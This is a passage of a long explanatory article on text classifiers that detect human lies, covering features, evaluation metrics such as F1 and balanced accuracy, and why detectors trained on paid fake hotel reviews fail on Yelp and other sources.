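# Text classifiers for human lies and why they fail on new kinds of text

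## What a lie classifier for text does and how to read its scores

Automatic deception detection from text is the attempt to tell honest from dishonest writing with a computer program, using only the words. The program is nearly always a text classifier, which assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, here "honest" or "deceptive". A researcher collects texts, establishes which are lies, trains the program on some of them, and counts how often it labels the rest correctly. The field draws on psychology, forensics and computational linguistics, and researchers have studied texts ranging from hotel reviews and court testimony to essays on abortion and messages in online games.

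Since about 2009, researchers have reported classifiers that label up to 90 per cent of texts correctly, far more than people do. But such classifiers often do little better than chance on texts from another source or about another topic. The reasons for this failure matter beyond the study of human lies, because researchers now also train classifiers to label the outputs of language models as deceptive. Understanding the failure requires some knowledge of how the classifiers work and, more than one might expect, of how their scores behave.

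### What counts as deceptive

A text is deceptive when its writer wants a reader to believe something that the writer does not believe, whether or not it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a story by Sartre, in which guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is. Ibbieta thinks the man is hiding with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, tells them he is in the cemetery. The comrade is in fact there, so Ibbieta's statement is true, but it is still a lie on the traditional definition.

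In the reverse case, a person says something false but believes it. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes that the Earth is flat and argues for it. That person is being honest, but the same argument would be deceptive if it came from someone who believes that the Earth is round. This is a problem for detecting lies from text, because in principle the same words can be labeled either honest or deceptive.

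A fact-checker compares a statement with the facts, whereas a lie classifier has to infer something about the writer's state of mind from the wording. People who build text collections label a fake review deceptive even if it fools nobody, although philosophers often reserve the verb "deceive" for attempts that succeed.

### Why readers cannot supply the labels

For most text-classification tasks, the labels come from readers. To train a program to recognise angry letters, for example, developers pay people to read letters and mark the angry ones. This does not work for lies, because readers cannot tell whether a writer is lying.

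*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard meta-analysis of how well people detect lies, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, which reflects a truth bias, a tendency to take most statements as honest whether or not they are. Of the 292 groups that gave lie-or-truth verdicts, fewer than one in seven averaged above 60 per cent, and the best averaged 73.

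Most of those judges watched or listened to a speaker, so the result might not carry over to writing. Bond and DePaulo compared the media directly where experiments allowed it. People who read transcripts did better than people who saw silent video, and did not differ significantly from people who could hear the speaker.

Labels from readers would therefore be wrong almost half the time, and a classifier trained on them would at best learn what people find suspicious. The labels need ground truth, which is knowledge of whether a text was honest that does not depend on any person's or program's reading of it. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) describes two ways to get it. The writer can disclose the label at the time of writing, typically because an experimenter has asked for a lie, or the researcher can rely on outside knowledge that a certain source produces deceptive material.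 A collection of texts gathered and labelled by one such procedure is called a corpus.

### From a sentence to a label

The corpus of 800 hotel reviews from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) became a common test case. The paper prints a fake review that illustrates the steps. The review opens, "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary."

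A classifier of the older type works on numbers, so the first step is to turn the sentence into a list of numbers. The simplest method counts words. The sentence has thirteen words, all different, so each gets a count of 1. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well ("my husband", "husband and", "and I") adds twelve more counts of 1. Single words and short runs of words are called n-grams. A unigram is one word and a bigram is two. The full list has a place for every word and word pair in the training texts, so for any one review nearly all the places hold a zero. Ott and colleagues then scaled each list to a length of 1 so that long reviews don't outweigh short ones. Ignoring the full stop, our sentence has 25 counts of 1, so its length is the square root of 25, which is 5, and each count becomes 1/5, or 0.2.

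A second method groups words by psychological meaning. The usual tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, a commercial program built around word lists for categories such as family, positive emotion or first-person pronouns. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program compares every word in a text with its lists and computes the percentage in each category. In the example, "my" and "I" are two first-person singular words out of thirteen, or about 15 per cent. The version that Ott and colleagues used sorted nearly 4,500 keywords into 80 categories, so it reduced a review of any length to 80 numbers. LIWC is attractive because psychologists have theories about such categories. One theory is that liars avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie. A measurable feature that supposedly differs between lies and truths is called a cue.

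The second step is to learn from the labelled examples how much each number should count, and for this many of the early studies used a linear support vector machine. One can picture each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The training procedure looks for a flat boundary with the honest texts on one side and the deceptive ones on the other, as far as possible from the nearest points of either group. The outcome is a weight for each feature, collected in a list *w*, and a constant *b*. A new text with feature list *x* gets its label from the sign of a sum:

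label = sign(*w* · *x* + *b*)

In the version by Ott and colleagues, a positive sum means honest and a negative sum means deceptive. Five features of the example sentence ("my", "I", "husband", "my husband" and "Chicago") were among the fifteen with the strongest weights towards deception in their best classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that these five each have a weight of −0.3, the other twenty each have a weight of +0.02, and *b* is zero. The five contribute 5 × 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.30 and the twenty contribute 20 × 0.2 × 0.02 = +0.08. The sum is −0.22, so the program labels the sentence deceptive.

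Training bases the weights on whatever separates the two piles of text, whether or not it has anything to do with lying. Liars might conceivably talk more about their husbands, but it is harder to see why the word "Chicago" would indicate a lie. The training procedure treats both kinds of difference the same way. A difference that comes from how someone collected the texts, rather than from lying, is a confound.

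Newer studies mostly replace the hand-made features with a transformer, a neural network that turns each word into a long list of numbers and then revises that list in each layer based on the other words in the text. The same word therefore gets different numbers in different contexts, unlike in a table of word counts. RoBERTa, a frequent choice, was first trained to fill in missing words in a very large body of ordinary text, which is called pre-training. To turn it into a lie classifier, a researcher adds a small output layer with two labels and continues training on the labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning. Velutharambath and Klinger fine-tuned a version with 12 layers and 125 million adjustable numbers, in six passes over the training texts.

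Transformers often do better than the older methods, but Velutharambath and colleagues point to conversational data on which BERT, the model that RoBERTa builds on, only matched an older type of network. Transformers are also harder to interpret. Anyone can check a support vector machine's list of weights for a word like "Chicago", but RoBERTa's 125 million numbers can't be read that way.

### What cross-validation measures

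A classifier can memorise its training texts, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it labels new ones. Researchers usually use *k*-fold cross-validation instead. They split the corpus into *k* equal parts, called folds, train a classifier on all but one, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, so every text gets its label from a classifier that was not trained on it.

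Ott and colleagues used five folds of 160 reviews. They put all the reviews of any one hotel into the same fold, so the classifier was always tested on hotels that were absent from its training data. They tuned the classifier's settings by a further round of cross-validation inside the training folds, without using the test reviews. Both precautions guard against leakage, meaning information shared between training and test texts that inflates the score. Leakage also commonly arises when the same author wrote texts in both sets. With these safeguards, their best classifier labelled 89.8 per cent of the reviews correctly.

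Five-fold cross-validation estimates in-domain accuracy, the share of correct labels on held-back texts from the same corpus as the training texts. If the honest texts in that corpus came from a website and the deceptive ones from paid workers, a classifier that has learned to tell website users from paid workers will score well on every fold, however the texts are divided. Transfer is performance on texts from a topic, corpus, kind of situation or kind of lie absent from training, so measuring it requires test texts from elsewhere. Velutharambath and Klinger, for example, trained on each of 14 corpora in turn and tested on all the others.

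### The scores

Studies of lie detection report their results in several different measures, and the choice can make the same performance look good or hopeless. All the measures come from four counts, and the arithmetic is the same for a program and a person. Ott and colleagues had three students judge 160 of the hotel reviews, half of them honest and half fake. The published rates for the second student correspond to these counts:

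| | Deceptive review | Honest review |
|---|---|---|
| Student's verdict: deceptive | 15 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false positives, FP) |
| Student's verdict: honest | 65 (false negatives, FN) | 76 (true negatives, TN) |

"Positive" here means "deceptive". The next table defines the measures and gives their values for the student and for an imaginary judge who calls all 160 reviews deceptive without reading them.

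| Measure | Formula | Student | Always "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP) | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.30 | 0.67 |

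Precision measures how often an accusation is correct, and recall measures the share of lies that get caught. The student rarely called a text fake and was mostly right when doing so, but missed four fakes out of five. This is an extreme case of truth bias. The opposite habit, calling most texts deceptive, is lie bias. Ott and colleagues could not show that the student's accuracy differed from chance.

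Accuracy is the most natural measure and works well when lies and truths are equally common, but it can be very misleading when they are not. About 5 per cent of the messages in a corpus from the strategy game *Diplomacy* are lies, so a program that calls every message honest has an accuracy of 0.95. Velutharambath and Klinger trained a classifier on this corpus that had the same accuracy and an F1 of 0. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving honest and deceptive texts equal weight, however many there are of each. Guessing, or always giving the same answer, results in a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Bond and DePaulo's 54 per cent is a balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on truths and on lies.

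Precision also changes with the share of deceptive texts, even when the classifier stays the same. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of deceptive texts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones has a precision of 0.9 when half the texts are deceptive. If only 50 of 1,000 texts are deceptive, it catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 honest texts. Its precision falls to 45/140, or 0.32, so about two-thirds of the texts it flags are honest.

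### The F1 of a judge who has read nothing

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. It is perhaps the most common measure in this field, and also the easiest to misread, as the last column of the table suggests. The judge who read nothing scored 0.67. That figure depends only on how many of the texts are deceptive. Let there be *n* texts, with a share *p* of them deceptive. Calling everything deceptive gives *pn* true positives, (1 − *p*)*n* false positives and no false negatives, hence

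F1 = 2*pn* / (2*pn* + (1 − *p*)*n*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.67. At *p* = 0.8 it is 0.89, and at *p* = 0.05 only 0.10.

A classifier with no information about the texts gets its highest expected F1 by calling every text deceptive. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for any classifier that gives every example the same score. Suppose a fraction *p* of *n* texts is deceptive and such a classifier calls *c* of them deceptive. It can expect *cp* true positives. Since 2TP + FP + FN equals the number of deceptive texts plus the number called deceptive, its expected F1 is 2*cp* / (*pn* + *c*). This grows as *c* grows, so it is highest when *c* = *n*. On a corpus where half the texts are deceptive, tossing a coin for each text gives an F1 of about 0.5 and calling every text deceptive gives 0.67, although neither method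 uses any information about the texts.

Whenever a study reports F1 for the deceptive label, it is worth comparing that score with the F1 from calling every text deceptive. On an evenly divided corpus, an F1 of 0.65 is below the 0.67 that this method gets. A judge with a low F1 can still have some skill. The first of the three students was right about 62 per cent of the reviews, significantly better than chance, but had an F1 of only 0.49 because the student labelled too few reviews deceptive. In a corpus drawn from *Box of Lies*, a television game in which guests describe hidden objects and may lie about them, 79.8 per cent of the statements are deceptive, so calling every statement deceptive gives an F1 of 0.89. Velutharambath and Klinger found exceptionally high F1 scores on this corpus for classifiers trained on other corpora, which they attributed to the surplus of deceptive labels.

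F1 leaves out true negatives, so it can change completely when the labels are swapped. A quick check is to compute it again with "honest" as the positive label. The judge who calls everything deceptive then scores 0. Some studies report the average of the two scores, called macro F1, which for that judge would be 0.33 on an evenly divided corpus and 0.44 on *Box of Lies*.

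## Fake hotel reviews: paid inventions against reviews that Yelp filtered out

Classifiers correctly label almost 90 per cent of the 800 hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues collected. The field's best-known failure appears in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013), where a classifier trained on these reviews was right only about 53 per cent of the time on reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate local businesses. The labels for the Yelp reviews came from the site's secret filter, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the reviews and how much from the labels.

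### The paid reviews and the TripAdvisor reviews

Ott and colleagues bought the deceptive half of their corpus on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anonymous workers do small paid tasks. They offered 400 tasks, 20 for each of the 20 Chicago hotels with the most TripAdvisor reviews, and accepted only one review per worker. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department, for a boss who wanted a fake customer review that sounded realistic and made the hotel look good. They paid one dollar for each accepted review. Workers had up to 30 minutes, but nearly 12 per cent of the reviews took less than one minute, and the quickest, at 114 words, took five seconds. Ott and colleagues suspect that these workers began writing before they formally accepted the task, to get around the time limit.

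For the honest half, they started from all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They dropped 3,130 with fewer than five stars, 41 that were not in English, 75 that were very short, and 1,607 by first-time reviewers, whom they thought more likely to write fakes. From the remaining 2,124 they picked 20 per hotel, with lengths similar to those of the fakes. Some of these reviews may still be fake. The researchers chose popular hotels to reduce that risk, since one more fake review does little for a hotel that already has hundreds.

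The two halves match in hotel, sentiment and length, but their writers differed in more than honesty. The honest reviewers had presumably stayed at the hotel and had posted on TripAdvisor before, whereas the paid workers knew the hotel from its website and wrote for a dollar.

The three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 per cent of the time. Neither way of pooling their verdicts beat the best student. A majority vote was right 58.1 per cent of the time, and calling a review fake if at least one student thought so was right 60.6 per cent of the time. The students also hardly agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

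The programs did far better, though their accuracy depended on the features. A support vector machine using only the frequencies of parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns, reached 73.0 per cent accuracy. LIWC's 80 categories gave 76.8, single words 88.4, and single words with word pairs 89.6. Adding LIWC to the single words and word pairs gave the 89.8 per cent mentioned earlier, which is not a significant improvement.

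Most of the accuracy therefore comes from particular words. "Floor", "bathroom", "small", "location" and the dollar sign were among the strongest signs of honesty, while "luxury", "vacation", "business" and "Hilton" pointed to deception. Ott and colleagues linked this to research in which liars had trouble inventing spatial detail. But the words may reflect what the writers knew rather than whether they lied, since someone who has only seen a hotel's website will find it easier to praise the luxury than to mention the size of the bathroom. The word "I" was also a strong sign of deception, although earlier studies had found that liars use it less. Ott and colleagues speculated that the workers stressed their own presence to seem credible, and took the result as evidence against a universal set of cues to deception.

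Ott, Cardie and Hancock repeated the exercise in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2013) with negative reviews, the kind a hotel might buy to hurt a competitor. They again bought 400 fakes on Mechanical Turk. Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021) report in *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* that the 400 honest reviews used for comparison had one or two stars and were sampled from six websites. Human judges correctly classified 61 per cent of the negative reviews, compared with 57 per cent of the positive ones, and classifiers based on words and short sequences of words again did far better.

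### The same method on Yelp

Yelp has used an automatic filter since 2005 to remove suspicious reviews from its normal listings. Yelp keeps the filter's workings a trade secret but made the filtered reviews public, so outsiders could compare them with the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues gathered reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area and treated the filtered ones as fake. The filter had removed 802 of the 5,678 hotel reviews and 8,368 of the 58,517 restaurant reviews, about 14 per cent of each.

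On this natural mix, a support vector machine had an F1 of 0.32 for both hotels and restaurants. By the formula in the previous section, calling every review fake would give 2 × 0.14 / 1.14, or 0.25, so the classifier had learned only a little.

Mukherjee and colleagues then balanced the two classes by randomly sampling the unfiltered reviews, which makes the scores comparable with those of Ott and colleagues. They also reimplemented the earlier method and ran it on the original 800 reviews, to check whether implementation details explained any difference. The table below gives accuracies in per cent. Each of the first five rows comes from five-fold cross-validation within one corpus. In the last three, the fake reviews used for training are paid inventions and the test reviews come from Yelp.

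| Training reviews | Test reviews | Single words | Words and word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid fakes and TripAdvisor | Same corpus | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| Yelp hotels | Same corpus | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Yelp restaurants | Same corpus | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Yelp popular hotels, 4–5 stars | Same corpus | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Yelp popular restaurants, 4–5 stars | Same corpus | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Paid fakes and TripAdvisor | Yelp, the same 20 hotels | 52.8 | 53.1 |
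| Paid fakes and unfiltered Yelp | Yelp, the same 20 hotels | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| Paid fakes and unfiltered Yelp | Yelp, other hotels | 52.7 | 53.2 |

The score in the first row is within a point of the original 89.6, which rules out a faulty program. The next four rows show that Yelp's filtered reviews are much harder to recognise by their wording, even for a classifier trained on other filtered reviews. Restricting the test to positive reviews of popular businesses, as in the original corpus, made little difference. Extra features didn't help much either. Mukherjee and colleagues tried LIWC categories, parts of speech and grammatical structure on the full hotel and restaurant data, and none took the accuracy above 68.1 per cent.

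The last three rows measure transfer. In each, the classifier caught only 31 to 35 per cent of the filtered reviews, compared with about 90 per cent of the paid fakes in cross-validation. If the test sets were exactly balanced, the precision and recall in these rows would imply accuracies between 54 and 58 per cent, which are somewhat higher than the reported ones but still poor.

The second of the three transfer tests is perhaps the most informative. The classifier was trained on honest reviews by ordinary Yelp users of the same hotels as in the test, but its accuracy rose by less than two points. One likely reason is that the easiest way to separate the training reviews is to distinguish Mechanical Turk workers from Yelp users. Yelp users wrote all the test reviews, so a classifier that has learned this difference will label most of them honest, which is consistent with the low recall.

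Low recall is also a problem for estimates of how common fake reviews are. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) used a classifier trained on the paid fakes to estimate the share of fakes on six review sites. It corrected for fakes the classifier missed, using a recall figure from cross-validation on the paid fakes themselves. Suppose the classifier had 90 per cent recall on the paid fakes but catches only 33 of the 100 fakes on a site. Ignoring false alarms, dividing 33 by 0.9 gives an estimate of about 37 fakes instead of 100.

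### Comparing the word frequencies

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to explain the gap by measuring how much the vocabulary of fake and honest reviews differs in each corpus. They merged all the fakes into one long document and all the other reviews into another, and estimated the probability of each word in both. Let *F*(*w*) be the probability of word *w* in the fakes and *N*(*w*) its probability in the non-fakes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of *F* from *N* is a sum over all words:

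KL(*F*‖*N*) = Σ *F*(*w*) log₂(*F*(*w*) / *N*(*w*))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if the fakes often use words that are rare in honest reviews. The order matters. KL(*N*‖*F*) is large if honest reviews often use words that are rare in fakes, and the two values usually differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives one value for both directions by comparing each distribution with their average, *M* = (*F* + *N*)/2:

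JS = ½ KL(*F*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*N*‖*M*)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for piles that have no words in common.

As an example, take a vocabulary of just two words, "nice" and "room". Suppose the fakes use each of them half the time, while in honest reviews "nice" has a probability of 0.1 and "room" 0.9. Then

KL(*F*‖*N*) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) = 1.161 − 0.424 = 0.737

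The divergence in the other direction is 0.531. The average of the two distributions gives "nice" a probability of 0.3 and "room" 0.7. The divergence from this average is 0.126 for the fakes and 0.168 for the honest reviews, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of these two, 0.147. This means that one random word provides 0.147 bits of information about which of two equally likely piles it came from, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the pile with certainty.

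The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.274 for the corpus of Ott and colleagues, compared with 0.118 for Yelp's hotel reviews and 0.096 for its restaurant reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the paid workers had faked reviews poorly, probably because they knew little about the hotels and had little to gain. The researchers thought Yelp's fakers wrote mostly like everybody else but overused a few words, such as "us", "price", "nice" and "deal". On Yelp, about 200 words accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the difference between the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions, compared with 20 per cent in the paid corpus.

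One problem with this analysis is that small collections tend to show larger divergences, because a rare word can appear in one collection and not the other by chance, and the paid corpus is by far the smallest. Mukherjee and colleagues do, however, report similar trends when they balanced the classes. A more serious problem is that some of the word frequencies they print are implausible. By those figures, honest reviewers of hotels on Yelp used "nice" and "stay" only about six times each per million words, and all 400 paid fakes together contain about five uses of "we". Yet the single fake that Ott and colleagues print as an example contains "we" five times. The divergences depend on the same frequencies, so the accuracies are firmer evidence that the paid fakes are easier to recognise. The idea that Yelp's fakers give themselves away by overusing a few words is weaker still, because a classifier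 that used the top-ranked words as features did no better.

### Five habits of reviewers

Because wording worked poorly, Mukherjee and colleagues turned to reviewers' behavior. They compared people who had written at least one filtered review with all the others on five measures.

| Behaviour | Authors of filtered reviews | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviews posted in one day | 75% posted six or more | 90% posted three or fewer |
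| Share of reviews with four or five stars | Above 80% for 85% of them | Spread widely |
| Average length of a review | Mostly up to 135 words | Above 200 words for 92% |
| Average distance from others' ratings of the same business | At least 2.5 stars for about 80% | Mostly up to 0.6 stars |
| Greatest similarity between two of their own reviews, from 0 to 1 | Above 0.3 for 70% | Up to 0.18 for 70% |

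A classifier using only these five behavioural features correctly classified 83.2 per cent of the hotel reviews and 82.8 per cent of the restaurant reviews. Adding word pairs raised those scores to 84.8 and 86.1 per cent. The 86 per cent that people often quote for behavioural features is this combined restaurant score, so it partly reflects the text. No single feature was essential. Removing review length, for example, lowered the combined hotel score from 84.8 to 79.7 per cent, still far above the score for wording alone.

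Behavioural features can't be tested on the corpus of Ott and colleagues because each worker was paid to write a single review and has no history as a reviewer.

### Whether Yelp's labels are ground truth

All the Yelp scores measure agreement with Yelp's filter. Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020), in *Fake opinion detection*, object that the filter's decisions are probabilistic guesses, so Mukherjee and colleagues did not know which reviews were deceptive. This matters most for the behavioural features. If the filter uses the number of reviews someone posts in a day, a classifier that uses the same number will tend to agree with the filter whether or not the reviews are fake. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the filter probably does rely on behaviour, so their score of 86 per cent may mainly reflect how well their classifier reconstructed the filter.

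They anticipated part of this objection. They left out features that filtering itself can change, such as the number of "useful" votes, since a hidden review gets few votes. They also gave four reasons to trust the filter:

- Wording separates filtered from unfiltered reviews better than chance, and the differences look like pretence.
- Behaviour separates them even better, and a genuine customer is unlikely to behave in these ways.
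- A statistical test confirms that each of the five habits is associated with filtering.
- Yelp had used the filter for years, which it would hardly have done if the filter didn't work.

The second and third reasons rest on the same evidence, and both assume that odd behaviour means dishonesty. An enthusiast who reviews a whole holiday in one evening would also post many short, positive reviews on the same day. Yelp accepts that its filter catches some genuine reviews, and Mukherjee later warned in the University of Houston's *Spotting the Fake Reviews* that suspicious patterns may not always indicate deception. The first reason would also hold if the filter picked out unusual customers, who may well write differently from regular ones. As for the last reason, a filter may be worth keeping for commercial reasons even if it's often wrong about individual reviews.

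Wrong labels alone probably don't explain the failed transfer. Suppose the classifier trained on paid fakes has a true accuracy of 0.89 on Yelp, the same as on its original data, and that a share *e* of Yelp's labels is wrong in each class, independently of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 0.89(1 − *e*) + 0.11*e*. For this to fall to 0.53, *e* would have to be 0.46, which would make Yelp's filter little better than chance. It is more plausible that the labels are somewhat noisy and that the paid fakes also differ from the fakes on Yelp.

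Fornaciari and colleagues tested the second part of this explanation without relying on a filter. Their corpus, DeRev, contains Amazon book reviews, including some that press articles had exposed as fake. They paid crowd workers to write matching fake reviews of the same books, and these differed significantly from the real fakes. When they trained classifiers on paid fakes, performance depended much more on how close the training texts were in domain to the target reviews than on whether they were untruthful. DeRev is small, with 118 honest and 118 deceptive reviews in the version that Papantoniou and colleagues used, and books are a different domain from hotels. Still, the study confirms, with much better ground truth than Yelp's filter provides, that paid inventions are poor substitutes for real fakes.

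Later text classifiers have predicted with higher accuracy which reviews Yelp filters out. Papantoniou and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Jia and colleagues in which a classifier using features such as a review's topics agreed with the filter on 81 per cent of reviews. This would be a clear advance on 68 per cent if the test set were evenly divided between filtered and unfiltered reviews, but on Yelp's natural mix it would be worse than calling every review honest, which would match the filter 86 per cent of the time.

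### Recruited reviewers

Many fake-review campaigns no longer resemble the task that Ott and colleagues set. Sellers recruit people on social media to buy a product, receive it and then post a five-star review. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues studied such campaigns on Amazon in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026). They based their labels on recruitment they observed directly, including in Facebook groups run by brokers, rather than on a platform's filter. They then tested whether a network method using only public data could find the same people, and it found 92.2 per cent of them. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it flagged, 87 were for products that also appeared in the recruitment campaigns.

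This is a much stronger test than agreement with Yelp's filter, because the evidence of recruitment is independent of the detector. However, the 92.2 per cent figure is recall, so it does not measure how many ordinary reviewers the method would wrongly flag. The number of false positives matters for the larger estimate by Overgoor and colleagues that nearly one in five of the five-star reviews in a 2023 Amazon collection belong to groups with strong evidence of coordinated recruitment.

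Recruited reviews are also a different kind of lie, because the reviewer has held the product and may not have invented any experience for a text classifier to detect. The reviewer may instead exaggerate an opinion or hide the arrangement with the seller. Some recruited reviewers may even like the product and write sincerely, although their reviews are still part of a dishonest campaign. A network method can find the campaign without determining how, or whether, each reviewer was dishonest.

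Such methods need records of who reviewed what and when. Salminen, Mustak and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding deception in the online marketplace*, note that privacy restrictions often keep researchers from getting behavioural data, so they use text instead. They collected 3,070 reviews from 307 people in the United Kingdom, half about real experiences and half about brands that don't exist. Transformers such as BERT recognised the fakes best. But these fakes were again written on request, so a high score on them doesn't resolve the problem Mukherjee and colleagues found with transfer to fake reviews posted online.

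### Reviews written by language models

Language models can now write fake reviews. Salminen and colleagues distinguish these from human-written fakes and study only the human-written ones, arguing that generated text has recognisable patterns and lacks the psychological traces of a person who is lying. They cite a 2022 study by Salminen and others in which classifiers were much better than people at recognising both kinds of fake. The generated reviews in that study came from GPT-2 and ULMFiT, two early language models whose text is much easier to recognise than that of current systems, so the same detectors may not work on newer text.

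Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not be a lie detector. A customer may ask a chatbot to turn a few truthful notes about a hotel into a polished review, which is honest if the customer believes what it says. The detector would also miss fake reviews written by people, and every fake in the corpus of Ott and colleagues is supposed to be human-written.

When a language model wrote all the fakes in a corpus and people wrote all the honest reviews, a classifier can score very well by recognising the machine's style instead of deception, much as it could score well on the paid fakes by recognising the workers' style. On a real website, machine-written reviews can also be honest. Suppose that of 1,000 reviews, 100 are fakes, all written by a language model, and 300 of the 900 honest customers also had a chatbot write theirs. A detector that identifies machine-written text perfectly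 would flag 400 reviews, 300 of them honest.

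## Collecting truths and lies that differ only in honesty

Ideally, the truths and lies in a corpus would differ only in honesty. This is hard to achieve because most ways of finding out who lied introduce some other difference, which depends on the method used. In Ott and colleagues' corpus of hotel reviews, for example, one group of people wrote the honest reviews and another wrote the fake ones.

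### Where the labels come from

The main sources are listed below.

| Source of the label | What it secures | What else may differ between truths and lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a paid writer | The researcher decides who lies, and about what | Writers, motives and knowledge of the subject, if the truths come from elsewhere |
| A platform's filter | Large numbers of real posts | Anything the filter relies on, such as how often someone posts |
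| Known buyers and sellers of fake reviews | Fakes that someone published to mislead customers | The products, their ratings and the writers' experience |
| The rules of a game | A label that follows from the game, and a reason to lie | The liar's role and goals in the game |
| The outcome of a trial | Lies with serious consequences | The speakers, their cases and their position in court |
| The writer's own report of what they believe | Access to the belief itself | Which views the writers hold, and which lies they are willing to admit |

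Instructed lies are the easiest to collect. *In Search of a Gold Standard in Studies of Deception* (Gokhman, Hancock and colleagues, 2012) calls them "sanctioned" because the researcher has permitted them. That permission probably changes how people write, since they have little to fear if the lie fails. The survey also describes a way to collect lies that nobody asked for. Levine and colleagues gave students a trivia quiz with an opportunity to cheat, and an interviewer later asked them whether they had cheated. The researchers knew the truth without relying on confessions. However, few students cheated and most of those who did admitted it, so collecting each lie takes a lot of work.

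Labels from a platform's filter, such as Yelp's, are only guesses, and so are labels from a rule of thumb. Some researchers have labelled duplicate reviews as fake. Fornaciari and colleagues removed 60 surplus copies from their collection of Amazon book reviews, and 54 of them were reviews of classics or of books by very famous writers, such as Rudyard Kipling and Stephen King, who had little reason to buy praise.

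Researchers can match truths and lies on other features, whatever the source. Gokhman and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of each, about the same hotels or products, with the same sentiment and the same requirements for length and quality. Their worked example, the corpus of Ott and colleagues, followed these rules but still mixed two sources.

### Smartphone reviews with one difference at a time

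Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much such a difference in source matters. They collected 4,168 smartphone reviews in which honesty, ownership of the phone and source of the review varied separately.

About half of the reviews came from participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Phone owners wrote 1,361 of these. They named the phones they had liked most and least, and wrote either an honest review or one with the opposite rating. Other participants wrote the remaining 723, inventing a positive and a negative review of phones from brands they had never owned. They could look the phones up online, but the form did not let them paste text. The other 2,084 reviews came from Amazon and had a "verified purchase" label, which Soldner and colleagues treated as a sign of honesty.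 They matched the Amazon reviews to the Prolific ones by phone and rating, but for 1,187 of them they could only find a match for a different phone, usually of the same brand.

They then trained classifiers to distinguish between two groups at a time, using words, word pairs, parts of speech and LIWC categories. Each classifier was an ensemble of randomised decision trees, tested by ten-fold cross-validation on equal numbers from each group. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

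| What differs | Groups compared | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Honest owners and lying owners, both on Prolific | 60.26 | 69.87 |
| Ownership | Lying owners and lying non-owners, both on Prolific | 63.41 | 58.61 |
| Source | Honest owners on Prolific and on Amazon | 88.33 | 85.23 |
| Honesty and ownership | Honest owners and lying non-owners, both on Prolific | 66.19 | 74.17 |
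| Honesty and source | Amazon reviewers and lying owners on Prolific | 86.94 | 84.44 |
| Honesty, ownership and source | Amazon reviewers and lying non-owners on Prolific | 88.12 | 87.26 |

The comparison in the bottom row resembles the design of Ott and colleagues, and its accuracy is close to their 89.8 per cent. The third row is the most important because nobody in that comparison was supposed to be lying, yet the classifier separated the two groups about as well as it separated Amazon reviews from fakes. An accuracy of 88 per cent on a corpus with two sources is therefore no evidence that a classifier can detect lies.

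The wording also suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise where reviews came from. Reviews from Prolific had more commas and used "smartphone" and "camera" more often, while Amazon reviews contained more personal pronouns and words about other people, perhaps because customers also wrote about delivery and refunds. Soldner and colleagues had tried to remove clues to the source, such as "verified purchase", by excluding features that did not vary within a class. This left less than 6 per cent of the single words, but the source was still easy to recognise.

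They express the effect of each confound as an "overestimation", which is the rise in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy for honesty alone. For positive reviews that also differ in source, this is

(86.94 − 60.26) / 60.26 = 0.443

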